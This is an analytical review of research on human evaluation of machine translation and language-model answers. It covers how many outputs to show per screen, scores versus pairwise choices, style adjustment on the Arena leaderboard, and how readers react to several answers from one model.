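### Whether the evaluators agreed more

The mean absolute difference between evaluators' scores fell from 20.0 points at k = 1 to 17.0 at k = 3. The 99% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the drop probably isn't due to chance. But this measure also falls when people use a narrower part of the scale, whether or not they agree more about which translation is better, and the translators did use a narrower part at k = 3. Scores for different translations on different screens were 22.2 points apart on average at k = 1 and 17.8 at k = 3, while those on the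 same screen at k = 3 were 12.9 points apart. The gap across screens therefore shrank by about 20%, compared with 15% for the difference between evaluators.

Zouhar and colleagues interpret the smaller gaps as a sign of consistency. That would be right for repeated scores of the same translation, but different translations may deserve different scores. A measure that doesn't depend on the width of the scale, such as agreement on which of two translations is better, would help to decide between consistency and compression. Ranking stability didn't fall with the compression, which gives the method some support, but it hardly rose. Tau increased from 0.802 to 0.813, about a quarter of the 0.044 change that one reversed pair among ten systems would cause.

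Showing more translations per screen (k) did not make evaluators more consistent with themselves. The difference between an evaluator's two scores for the same translation was 9.7 points at k = 1 and 10.5 at k = 3, a change within the margin of error. Consistency was clearly worse at k = 2 (14.1 points), and the usual explanations for side-by-side judgement don't predict that two would be worse than both one and three. The lowest value, 8.4 at k = 4, may partly reflect the study's design. If the researchers placed translations on screens entirely at random, the chance that a hidden duplicate appeared on the same screen as its original was (k − 1)/11, which is zero at k = 1 and 27% at k = 4. Evaluators who notice two identical columns will give them the same score.

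There is therefore fairly good evidence that evaluators work faster when they see several translations instead of one, but it is uncertain whether their judgements are better. The evidence for showing exactly three is weak, because two took almost as little time per translation, and with four, evaluators were more consistent with themselves but agreed less with each other.

### The ranking of the human translation

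With no gold label for any of the translations, nobody can say which value of k produced the most accurate scores. The final ranking offers a hint, because one of the ten translations was the work of a professional. These are the average scores of the five best translations at k = 1, with the mean of all ten for comparison:

| Translations per screen | Professional translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Command A | Claude 4 | Mean of all ten |
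|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 76.8 |

The human translation ranked fifth at k = 1, tied for fourth at k = 2, and ranked third at k = 3 and k = 4. Every translation scored higher when shown with others than when shown alone, but the human translation gained 5.8 points between k = 1 and k = 3, while Command A gained 1.6 and Claude 4 gained 2.8. The gap between the human translation and Gemini fell from 4.9 points to 1.9.

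The difference between the rankings at k = 1 and k = 3 may be noise. Small differences between similar systems often are, and the tau of 0.82 between these rankings is about what Zouhar and colleagues found between partial and full data within one condition. But the order of all ten translations was identical at k = 3 and k = 4, which makes a real shift more likely. Perhaps a translator who sees only one version penalises free but skilful wording, and sees its merits when the alternatives are more literal. If the professional's translation really was among the best, the larger displays gave the better ranking. However, current systems may translate these texts better than a professional does, in which case the ranking at k = 1 would be closer to the truth.

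### How much neighbouring translations mattered

The old worry about five-way ranking was that a system's result depended on the outputs shown beside it. Zouhar and colleagues could test this because the same translation appeared with different neighbours on different screens. Stronger neighbours lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, compared with weaker ones. The effect was small at k = 2 (0.3 points) and largest at k = 3, where it was 1.4 points with strength measured by the neighbours' average score and 0.6 points with strength measured by the best neighbour's score.

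Zouhar and colleagues relate this to the decoy effect, but it is closer to simple contrast, since a translation looks worse beside a good one whether or not the good one is better in every respect. They also say the effect is smaller than the differences between systems. This is true for most of the systems, but Gemini and Algharb were only 0.6 points apart at k = 3, and Claude 4 and Command A only 0.8. A system whose translations were shown beside unusually strong or weak ones could therefore swap places with the next system in the ranking. Zouhar and colleagues guarded against this by choosing at random which translations appeared together.

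They checked two other possible biases. Seeing the same mistake in several similar translations might make translators look for it, which would lower the scores of translations that resemble their neighbours. On average, the difference was only 0.2 points, ranging from 0.4 points higher at k = 2 to 1.1 points lower at k = 4. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score.

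These small contextual effects contrast with the preference reversals found between evaluating consumer products jointly and evaluating them separately. One reason may be that the translators had a fixed scale with written descriptions, while Hsee's student participants had to price unfamiliar machines. The translators had also seen other translations of the same document on earlier screens, so even at k = 1 they were not judging in complete isolation.

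### Clearer guidelines with one translation

Zouhar and colleagues changed the instructions as well as the display, and tested the instructions separately in a smaller experiment with four systems. Translators used either the existing form of error span annotation or the new form, always with one translation per screen. The existing form had a continuous slider with four labelled points. The new form had steps of five, fuller descriptions of each score range, a colour-coded scale and an interactive tutorial.

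| One translation per screen | Existing guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 151.0 | 167.3 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Difference between evaluators | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Difference within an evaluator | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Ranking stability | 0.964 | 0.962 |

The new guidelines reduced the difference between evaluators by 2.5 points, almost as much as showing three translations instead of one (3.0 points). Translators also marked more errors with the new guidelines, so less thorough work can't explain the reduction. The improvement is more impressive because the translators had used the existing form before but not the new one. Ranking stability did not improve, although Zouhar and colleagues write that it did.

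The new, better guidelines take about 11% more time per segment. Showing three translations saves 31% of the time relative to showing one under the new guidelines, so the saving relative to the older method is probably smaller. It would be about 23% if the two effects simply multiply.

The two experiments used different translators and a different mix of systems, and together these differences affected the results more than any change in k. Both experiments had a condition with one translation per screen under the new guidelines. In that condition, translators took 167.3 seconds per segment and marked 3.5 errors in the small experiment, compared with 77.8 seconds and 1.9 errors in the main one.

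### Marking errors in two translations side by side

Song and colleagues tested a narrower change, from one translation to two, but their measures fill some of the gaps. Translators evaluated news translated from Chinese into English and from English into German under three conditions. In the first, they saw one translation and marked each error with a category and a severity, from which a formula computed the score. In the second, they did the same for two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better and by how much. The same three translators evaluated a given document in all three conditions.

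The pairs of systems were deliberately close in quality. Song and colleagues measured agreement on whether the first translation was better, worse or equal, using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two evaluators. Alpha here depends on how evaluators rank the translations, not on how widely they spread their scores, so scoring within a narrower range can't inflate it, though it can reduce a mean absolute difference.

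| Measure | Language pair | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between evaluators (alpha) | Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement between evaluators (alpha) | English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Pairs judged equal | Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Pairs judged equal | English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

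Side-by-side error marking improved agreement in both language pairs, though only slightly for Chinese to English. This is some evidence that seeing two translations helps people agree on which is better, not just give similar scores. Choosing between two translations without marking errors improved agreement much less. Song and colleagues suggest that weighing accuracy, style and everything else in one decision is more mentally demanding than marking errors one at a time. Agreement was highest on the shortest segments in both side-by-side conditions, which fits that explanation.

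Showing two translations side by side had its largest effect on how consistently translators marked shared errors, which Zouhar and colleagues did not measure. Two translations of a sentence often contain the same mistake, and a fair evaluator should mark it in both. When translators saw one translation at a time, they marked a shared error in the same place in 26.8% of cases for Chinese to English and 45.1% for English to German. When they saw the two side by side, the figures rose to 67.5% and 78.7%. This would explain why more pairs ended in ties, because an evaluator who marks a shared mistake in only one translation creates a false difference between the two.

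The comparison has a serious weakness. The judgements of single translations date from 2023 and originally served a different purpose, while the side-by-side judgements date from 2024, when the translators had another year of practice. Practice alone could have made them more consistent. Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that never appeared side by side, by 20.1 percentage points for Chinese to English and 17.9 for English to German, which suggests that practice or something similar had an effect.

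Subtracting this general improvement from the improvement in pairs that appeared together leaves 20.6 points for Chinese to English and 15.7 for English to German, which practice can't easily explain. The true effect of the display may be larger. Song and colleagues think that working with two translations sharpened the translators' standards in general. If so, part of the improvement in the other pairs also came from the display.

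Translators working from Chinese into English marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations, whereas people in the Japanese experiment marked fewer errors. Some of the accuracy errors were ones that the same translators had earlier put under terminology or style. But Song and colleagues also reviewed 50 segments from one system and found many accuracy errors that had gone unmarked in the single-translation condition. English to German showed no comparable shift. A side-by-side display can thus draw attention to errors that people miss in a single translation, at least in some materials. The extra year of practice could account for some of the increase, and neither experiment has an independent list of true errors to check the marks against.

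The display made little difference to how systems ranked. All three conditions picked the same winner in all five Chinese-to-English pairs and in four of the five English-to-German pairs. The one exception came from the choice-only condition, where the difference was not statistically significant. In side-by-side error marking, evaluators marked one set of GPT-4 translations twice, each time next to a different competitor, and its normalised scores were −0.29 and −0.31. The Japanese experiment also found that neighbouring translations had small effects. Someone who only needs to know which of two systems is better could use the choice-only format, which Song and colleagues estimate to be about a third cheaper than marking errors in single translations.

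### Images

A person can take in four pictures much faster than four paragraphs, so images may suit larger displays. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *K-Sort Arena*, a voting website, on this idea. Visitors see images or videos from four anonymous generators and either choose the best or rank all four. After every vote, the system updates its estimate of each generator's ability and the uncertainty around that estimate.

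Li and colleagues based the number four on simulations. They invented 50 models with a known true order, generated votes by computer and counted the rounds of voting needed to recover that order. Comparing four models per round took about half as many rounds as comparing two. With six, the ranking came close to the true order sooner, but it then fluctuated slightly before settling, so six gained little over four.

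Halving the number of rounds while doubling the images per round leaves voters looking at the same number of images in total. Ranking four images also takes four clicks, against one for a pair. Fewer rounds may therefore not mean less effort, unless people judge each image faster when it appears with others. K-Sort Arena claims to be 16.3 times as efficient as a traditional voting site (716 rounds against 11,692), but that figure reflects a different statistical model and a cleverer way of choosing which models to compare, as well as the larger number of images per round.

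More importantly, the simulated votes depended only on the models' abilities and random noise. The simulations therefore assume that votes don't become less accurate as more outputs are shown, an assumption the translation experiments were meant to test. Li and colleagues did collect more than 1,000 votes from professors and graduate students who work on image and video generation, but they used them to build a leaderboard, not to compare values of k.

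Annotators who see several images together can also agree strongly on a question that has no right answer. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) showed annotators three photographs of people and asked which person was the most different. In 100 of these sets, one photograph differed from the other two in the person's perceived gender expression, and another differed in skin tone. The annotators' consensus choice was the photograph that differed in gender expression in 81 sets and the one that differed in skin tone in 11. Their agreement shows what people notice first in such a set. The choice also depends on the other two photographs, since the same person could stand out in one set but not in another.

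## Studies comparing separate scores with choices between outputs

In the translation experiments, showing two outputs instead of one rarely changed which system won. But a system's result averages over many outputs, so evaluators could reverse their verdicts on many individual pairs without changing the winner. If people score answer A above answer B when they read each alone but prefer B when they read both together, the display may have changed their verdict, or they may just be inconsistent. Few studies can distinguish between these explanations.

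### Scores converted into preferences

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats on answers by Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated language model. Crowdworkers scored 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Other crowdworkers saw the same answers in 500 pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item. To compare the formats, they counted the higher-scored answer in each pair as preferred and equal scores as a tie. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

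| Implied by separate scores | Direct choice: equal | Direct choice: answer 1 | Direct choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, which matches the roughly 60% disagreement reported in the abstract. Most of this disagreement came from pairs that tied in one format but not the other (45.0% of all pairs). Only 14.2% of pairs had opposite winners in the two formats. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

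A tie in one format and a preference in the other is weak evidence of a contradiction. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so an evaluator with a slight preference between two good answers could easily have given both a 6. The choice form also included a note to use the "equal" option sparingly, which discouraged ties.

The bigger problem is that one group of 13 people gave the scores and another group of 13 made the choices, so the comparison mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement for choices. One person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two was a tie. By the same rule, the scores and choices in the table match 63.1% of the time (40.6 + 45.0/2). People's choices therefore agreed with other people's scores about as well as with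 other people's choices.

The format may still have had an effect. The 63.1% compares two combined judgements, which should be less noisy than the single person's choice behind the 62.7%. Two groups of three who both made choices would probably have agreed more often. But the 60% figure clearly doesn't estimate how often the format changes a verdict.

Bansal and colleagues also asked people to score both answers from 1 to 7 while seeing them together. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by the separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Since people gave scores in both cases, the disagreement can't be due to a difference between scoring and choosing. It could be due to seeing two answers at once or to noise.

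### What people weighed in each format

The crowdworkers' explanations suggest why verdicts might change. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, with strict rules for using two people's names. Neither answer followed the rules. The first was short and plain, while the second told a longer story about peeling an orange. Two of the three people who compared them chose the story, and one of them found the short answer boring by comparison. People who scored the answers separately gave the short one 4 and the story 2, because the story broke more rules. They seem to have checked each answer against the instructions, whereas the people who saw both compared the answers with each other.

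Generalising from this about what each format favours is risky, because the paper's abstract describes a nearly opposite case in which people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing between answers.

The format also affected a comparison of training methods. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models, which predict how much evaluators will like an answer, one on GPT-3.5's scores and the other on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 prompts. When people chose between these answers and those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for Alpaca answers picked at random. When people scored answers separately, the improvements over random picking were only 4.3 and 5.0 points. Training on choices therefore looked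 better when people chose between answers, but there was no clear difference when they scored them.

### Overall scores and marked errors

A single overall score hides what the evaluator cared about, whether they saw one answer or two. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried to recover this. One group of crowdworkers gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using any criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Both groups saw two answers at a time, so the study compares questions, not values of k. The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero:

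overall score ≈ b − Σ wⱼeⱼ

Here eⱼ records whether the answer contains error j, wⱼ is the number of points subtracted for that error, and b is the predicted score of an answer with no errors. Refusals lowered the predicted score the most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request. Four kinds of error had zero weight, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so evaluators may still care about them.

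The low weight on factual errors could mean that evaluators didn't mind them or didn't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they often didn't notice them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively, and themselves checked a sample of the answers. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
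|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which would explain why they contained fewer errors. The researchers checked about 60 answers per style and knew the hypothesis, so the differences in their column are uncertain. But the 22-point gap between the columns for assertive answers is too large to dismiss.

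Overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Asking evaluators to mark errors instead of giving an overall score therefore may not remove the influence of confident wording. Evaluators' general impressions also affected the errors they marked. When the researchers included answers to a different prompt, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

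The order of questions also affected overall scores. People who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error. An evaluator's verdict on an answer can therefore change even when k stays the same.

### Recent studies with both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two formats using paintings rather than AI outputs. Fifteen experts each scored 50 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and also compared the paintings in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on choices (Kendall's W of 0.795) than when based on scores (0.697), on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The experts had also discussed which paintings were of high, medium and low quality. When the researchers took one painting from each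 level, choices gave the right order 92% of the time and scores 86%.

This is good evidence that choices gave a less noisy ranking, but each expert made 612 comparisons per quality and gave only 50 scores. Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept this advantage when the number of judgements was equal. A ranking doesn't show whether even the best painting is any good, so the researchers used choices to order the paintings and scores to place them on the five-point scale. None of these measures shows how often an expert's choices contradicted that expert's own scores.

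*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports a clear reversal in the ranking of its two entries in a competition for AI that answers questions using retrieved documents. Assessors who compared whole answers side by side favoured the first system on 13 of 17 topics (p = 0.006). But the second system did better on coverage, which is not an overall score but measures how many of the points in a rubric an answer includes. If side-by-side display makes omissions easier to see, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts, the more complete answers should have had an advantage. The paper considers readability and style as possible reasons why assessors may have preferred the first system.

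Other recent studies collect both scores and preferences but can't isolate the effect of seeing two outputs. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators scored two answers and then stated a preference, but both answers were on the screen throughout. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) came closer by having experts score four responses to a request for advice one at a time and then rank them. But the ranking always came second, so the experts may have tried to stay consistent with their scores. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had three annotators score each answer in one study and a single annotator compare each pair in another.

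A better experiment would give the same people both formats in random order, and have them judge some items twice in the same format. The repeated judgements would show how often people contradict themselves when the format stays the same, which is the baseline for judging how much the format matters.

That baseline matters especially when evaluators can't declare a tie. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of automated judges, GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for paired answers differed by an average of only 0.19 on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose a winner, it often picked a different one when asked again.

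### A decoy in health information

Adding a worse third option might also change a judgement. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested this with web pages about COVID-19 treatments. They analysed data from 540 people without medical training, who each opened at least 12 articles and rated their credibility. Some search results contained a misleading target article. For half the participants, the results also included a decoy, a more obviously false article on a similar subtopic. If the decoy made the target look better by comparison, the target's rating should have risen.

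The table shows the target's average rating without and with the decoy. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Participants compared | Blood pressure drugs | Hydroxychloroquine | Monoclonal antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.95 → 3.98 | 3.68 → 3.62 | 3.96 → 4.01 |
| Opened the decoy before the target | 3.95 → 4.44* | 3.68 → 3.82 | 3.96 → 3.82 |
| Opened all of the first three articles | 4.02 → 3.83 | 3.56 → 3.56 | 3.62 → 4.03* |
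| Had a prior view on the question | 4.03 → 4.00 | 3.43 → 3.97* | 3.95 → 4.22 |
| Were unsure beforehand | 3.91 → 3.98 | 3.97 → 3.40* | 3.97 → 3.89 |

Among all participants, the decoy had no significant effect on any topic. This is the most trustworthy result because participants were randomly assigned to see a decoy or not. Many participants never opened the decoy, which could have hidden an effect, but the results in the smaller groups were inconsistent. No topic had a significant increase in more than one of these groups, and one significant change was a decrease.

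In the comparison for people who opened the decoy first, the ratings without the decoy are identical to those for everyone. This suggests that the researchers compared a self-selected group with an unselected one, which is a further problem because people who open the top result first may differ from others in how much they trust what they read.

Liu and He found decoy effects more often in language models from 2024 than in people, especially when a model had access to its earlier ratings. The experiment gives little reason to expect that an obviously bad answer will make a misleading one seem more credible to human evaluators.

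### Votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that collects pairwise judgements. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. As of 22 November 2026, the site had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models (Arena, 2026).

The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength β. Leaving ties aside, the probability that model A beats model B is

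P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

A computer finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In November, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the next one by 1,527 to 1,520, which corresponds to a win rate of only 51%.

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

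P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + Σ γⱼxⱼ))

Each xⱼ is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and γⱼ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. The features were length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For length, the difference is (LA − LB)/(LA + LB) before rescaling, so it is 0.2 when answer A has 600 words and answer B has 400. Estimating the strengths and style effects together is meant to produce new strengths that show how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

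When LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, adjusted its ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later added emoji and how positive an answer sounds to the features adjusted for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

Small changes in the style adjustment could reorder the current leaders. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over the second model equals about 0.04 in the exponent of the formula. If its answers had an average length value of 0.2 against the second model's, and the adjustment underestimated the effect of length by 0.2, correcting that would erase the lead. Both 0.2 figures are hypothetical, but the seven-point lead is real, and the models in fifth to tenth place were all within six points of each other.

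### Length and content that needs length

Vote records can show that longer answers win more often, but not why. If someone asks about the side effects of five drugs, an answer that covers all five will usually be longer than one that covers two. A voter who likes long answers and a voter who wants all five drugs covered will then cast the same vote.

If completeness is missing from the formula, its effect becomes part of the estimated effect of length. Roughly,

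estimated γ ≈ γ + θλ

where γ is now the true effect of length itself, θ is the effect of completeness on votes, and λ is how much completeness rises with length. An estimate of 0.3 could mean that voters simply like length (γ = 0.3, θλ = 0), or that they only care about completeness (γ = 0, θλ = 0.3). In the first case, the style adjustment removes a bias. In the second, it penalises models for giving complete answers. More votes would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise without showing which case is true.

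The formula's separate strength for each AI model accounts for one model being better than another overall. It doesn't solve this problem, because a model may write more than usual on exactly those prompts where there is more useful information to give. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tone, since positive wording may go together with better answers, and they describe their analysis as observational.

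The effect of length also depends on the answers being compared. Alpaca's answers had a limit of 128 tokens (short pieces of text), and the chosen and rejected ones both averaged 49.5 words. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. An experiment can separate length from content by randomly assigning people to longer or shorter versions of the same content, as some studies of AI explanations have done.

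### Two readings of a reversal

When people score A above B separately but choose B when they see both, the choice may be the better judgement. Seeing a second answer can reveal a mistake in the first, as with the conflicting dates for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, or a point the first left out. The translators who saw two versions together were much better at marking an error that appeared in both, and the art experts' choices matched their agreed quality levels more closely than their scores did.

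Choosing between outputs may also be worse than scoring them separately, because a comparison can give too much weight to differences that are easy to see. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, evaluators compared deliberately flawed answers and judged those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or ungrammatical. A reader can see at once which of two answers is longer or better written, but usually has to look something up to tell which is more accurate.

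Which interpretation is right can depend on how people will use the answers. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so a slight difference in tone that is noticeable only side by side may not matter to them, but a wrong drug dose matters even if they don't notice it.

For factual answers, gold labels could show whether comparing outputs helps evaluators judge correctly. If it does, the direct choice should be right more often than the scores in pairs where the two formats give opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues had no independent standard for the 14.2% of pairs where this happened, and Arena's votes lack one too.

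## Reader experiments with several answers from one model

Some experiments have shown people one or more answers that a single model gave to a factual question with a known answer.

### A question about Nobel Prizes

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) began by examining how answers from one model differ. They had the version of ChatGPT available in September 2023 answer 20 questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared 60 pairs of its answers. In some pairs the main answer differed, and in others it was the same but the supporting details differed in content, number or depth. Most often, only the wording differed.

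The main experiment used one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? ChatGPT sometimes correctly named the United Kingdom and sometimes named Germany. The researchers edited one passage of each kind so that both made the same points about different countries, then produced two paraphrases of each. They showed each of 252 online participants from the US and UK one, two or three of these passages. Eighteen participants read each of the 14 ordered combinations of right and wrong passages.

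Participants first answered the question from their own knowledge. They then read the passages, without searching for information, and answered three comprehension questions: one on the main answer, one on a detail that depended on the country, and one on a detail that was the same in every passage. Finally, they rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

People who saw conflicting passages gave the AI lower ratings, whether they saw two passages or three (regression coefficient −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.09). One participant who saw two answers wrote that there was no way to know which was accurate, but another still thought the reasoning seemed sound. Lower ratings are reasonable here because two different answers to this question can't both be right. Readers whose passages all wrongly named Germany had no such conflict to warn them of the error.

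### How often readers changed their answers

Lee and colleagues also counted how many readers switched from their first answer to the AI's, and the table shows the results. When three passages conflicted, the researchers treated the answer given by most of the passages as the AI's.

| Passages shown | Reader wrong at first, AI right | Reader right at first, AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 14 of 15 |
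| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 21 of 21 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 | 19 of 21 |
| Three that conflicted | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 | 38 of 54 |

When there was no conflict, 54 of 57 readers (95%) adopted the AI's answer, including 18 of the 19 who had been right. A single passage persuaded 14 of 15 people, so adding passages that agreed with it could hardly persuade more. Computer output can be persuasive even without evidence. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites older research in which people became more confident in a spreadsheet just from seeing it produce values.

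When three passages conflicted, 38 of 54 readers (70%) adopted the majority answer. They did so about as often when the majority was wrong (69%) as when it was right (71%). This fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' suggestion that conflict encourages people to examine the passages critically, because critical readers should resist a wrong majority more often than a right one. Conflict seems to have reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance by similar amounts.

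Some readers said they picked the passage that seemed more logical, more fluent or closer to what they already believed. The researchers had matched the passages closely, so logic and fluency did little to help readers identify the right country.

The drop from 95% to 70% may also overstate the effect of conflict, because some of the readers without conflict saw only one or two passages. Among readers who saw three, 19 of 21 switched when the passages agreed and 38 of 54 when they conflicted. With so few readers, that difference could be chance. The counts also leave out readers who started with a wrong answer and saw a wrong majority, some of whom may have learned the right answer from the third passage, so we can't tell from the table whether conflict raised or lowered accuracy overall.

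### Whether conflict improved comprehension

Average comprehension scores were similar whether passages agreed or conflicted. Lee and colleagues conclude that conflict improved comprehension, but the improvement appears only in a regression that adjusts for other variables, including the share of correct passages and whether the first passage was correct. The regression coefficient for conflict was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20).

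The trouble with this regression is that conflict depends entirely on the share of correct passages. The paper lists separate indicators for sets in which 33%, 50%, 66% or 100% of the passages were correct. Each indicator, written C here, is 1 for readers who saw such a set and 0 for everyone else. Passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong, so

conflict = C₃₃ + C₅₀ + C₆₆

If all these variables are in the regression, adding 0.1 to the coefficient for conflict and subtracting 0.1 from each of the other three leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the data can't determine how much of a score to attribute to conflict. Dropping C₅₀ would produce a definite coefficient, but that coefficient would compare people who saw one right and one wrong passage with people who saw only wrong ones. The first group may have scored higher just because they had seen the right answer.

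The simple averages don't have this problem, because the design had already balanced the main things the regression adjusted for. In both the agreeing and the conflicting sets, half the passages were right, and the first passage was right half the time. The averages differed little between the two sets.

"Comprehension" is also a misleading name for the score. The researchers marked the first question against the true answer, so a reader who correctly understood that both passages named Germany was marked wrong. The third question is the best test of careful reading, because its answer was the same in every passage. Conflict had no significant effect on scores for that question. If conflict had made people read more carefully, those scores should have risen too.

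The regression effect was significant for two passages (0.11) but not for three. Lee and colleagues suggest that readers of three passages had too much to read and fell back on majority voting. This is plausible, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ.

Lee and colleagues reweighted the responses to imitate AI models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Reading two passages had a positive estimated effect on comprehension at every accuracy level, while reading three had a negative one. The advantage of two passages grew as the imitated model became more accurate, which is hard to explain by conflict between the passages. If a model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, two answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a model that is right half the time but only 4% for one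 that is right 98% of the time. At the highest accuracy levels, the comparison is mostly between 18 people who read one right passage and 18 who read two. Reading the same points twice may have helped them, or the groups may have differed by chance.

The paper recommends showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. Showing one answer saves readers time, but in the reweighted scores the second passage helped most at high accuracy. The recommendation to show two relies on one question about one topic, and a question with a less tempting wrong answer might give a different result. The evidence that conflicting answers lower people's opinion of a model is much stronger than the evidence that they help people understand or judge an answer.

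Later work supports the effect on trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model. People followed wrong answers less often when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who got a chatbot to give contradictory information also generally ended up with little confidence in its answer.

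The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study were within individual answers and arose naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in ways that also made people suspicious. A drop in reliance on wrong answers is useful, but contradictions may also put people off right answers, as conflicting passages did in the Nobel Prize experiment.

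### One answer against ten

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed readers many more answers at once, up to ten. Nineteen people, mostly graduate students, each answered one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, a logic puzzle about siblings, or how a senior engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. They then saw GPT-4's answers to the same question in three displays, which showed one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. After each display, they completed questionnaires on workload, trust and how human the AI seemed.

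The display had no significant effect on any questionnaire. That is weak evidence that the number of answers doesn't matter, because a within-person comparison of 19 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two thirds of a standard deviation. Each question also had only four or five readers. Swoopes and colleagues report some low p-values from later comparisons between questions, but present them as possibly faulty hints for larger studies.

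The lack of a significant difference in workload is surprising, since ten answers take longer to read than one. Participants had up to two minutes for one answer and up to four minutes for ten without highlighting, an average of at most 24 seconds for each of the ten. Swoopes and colleagues suggest that participants may not have read the ten answers closely enough to feel the extra load.

In the interviews, several participants treated agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. One, who repeatedly saw the same main answer about Jupiter, said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the model might be drawing on a reliable database. After seeing varied answers to the logic puzzle, one participant concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about".

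Variation didn't always lower trust. One person who read about the lightbulb thought the differing answers showed that the model was knowledgeable, whether or not all the facts were true. Participants who asked for advice were more open to disagreement between answers, and one said that having more answers made it easier to find something they approved of. Such a reader may trust the model more because they can choose the answer they already prefer. The averages could therefore hide opposite reactions, as in the choice-overload experiments, though 19 people are too few to establish this.

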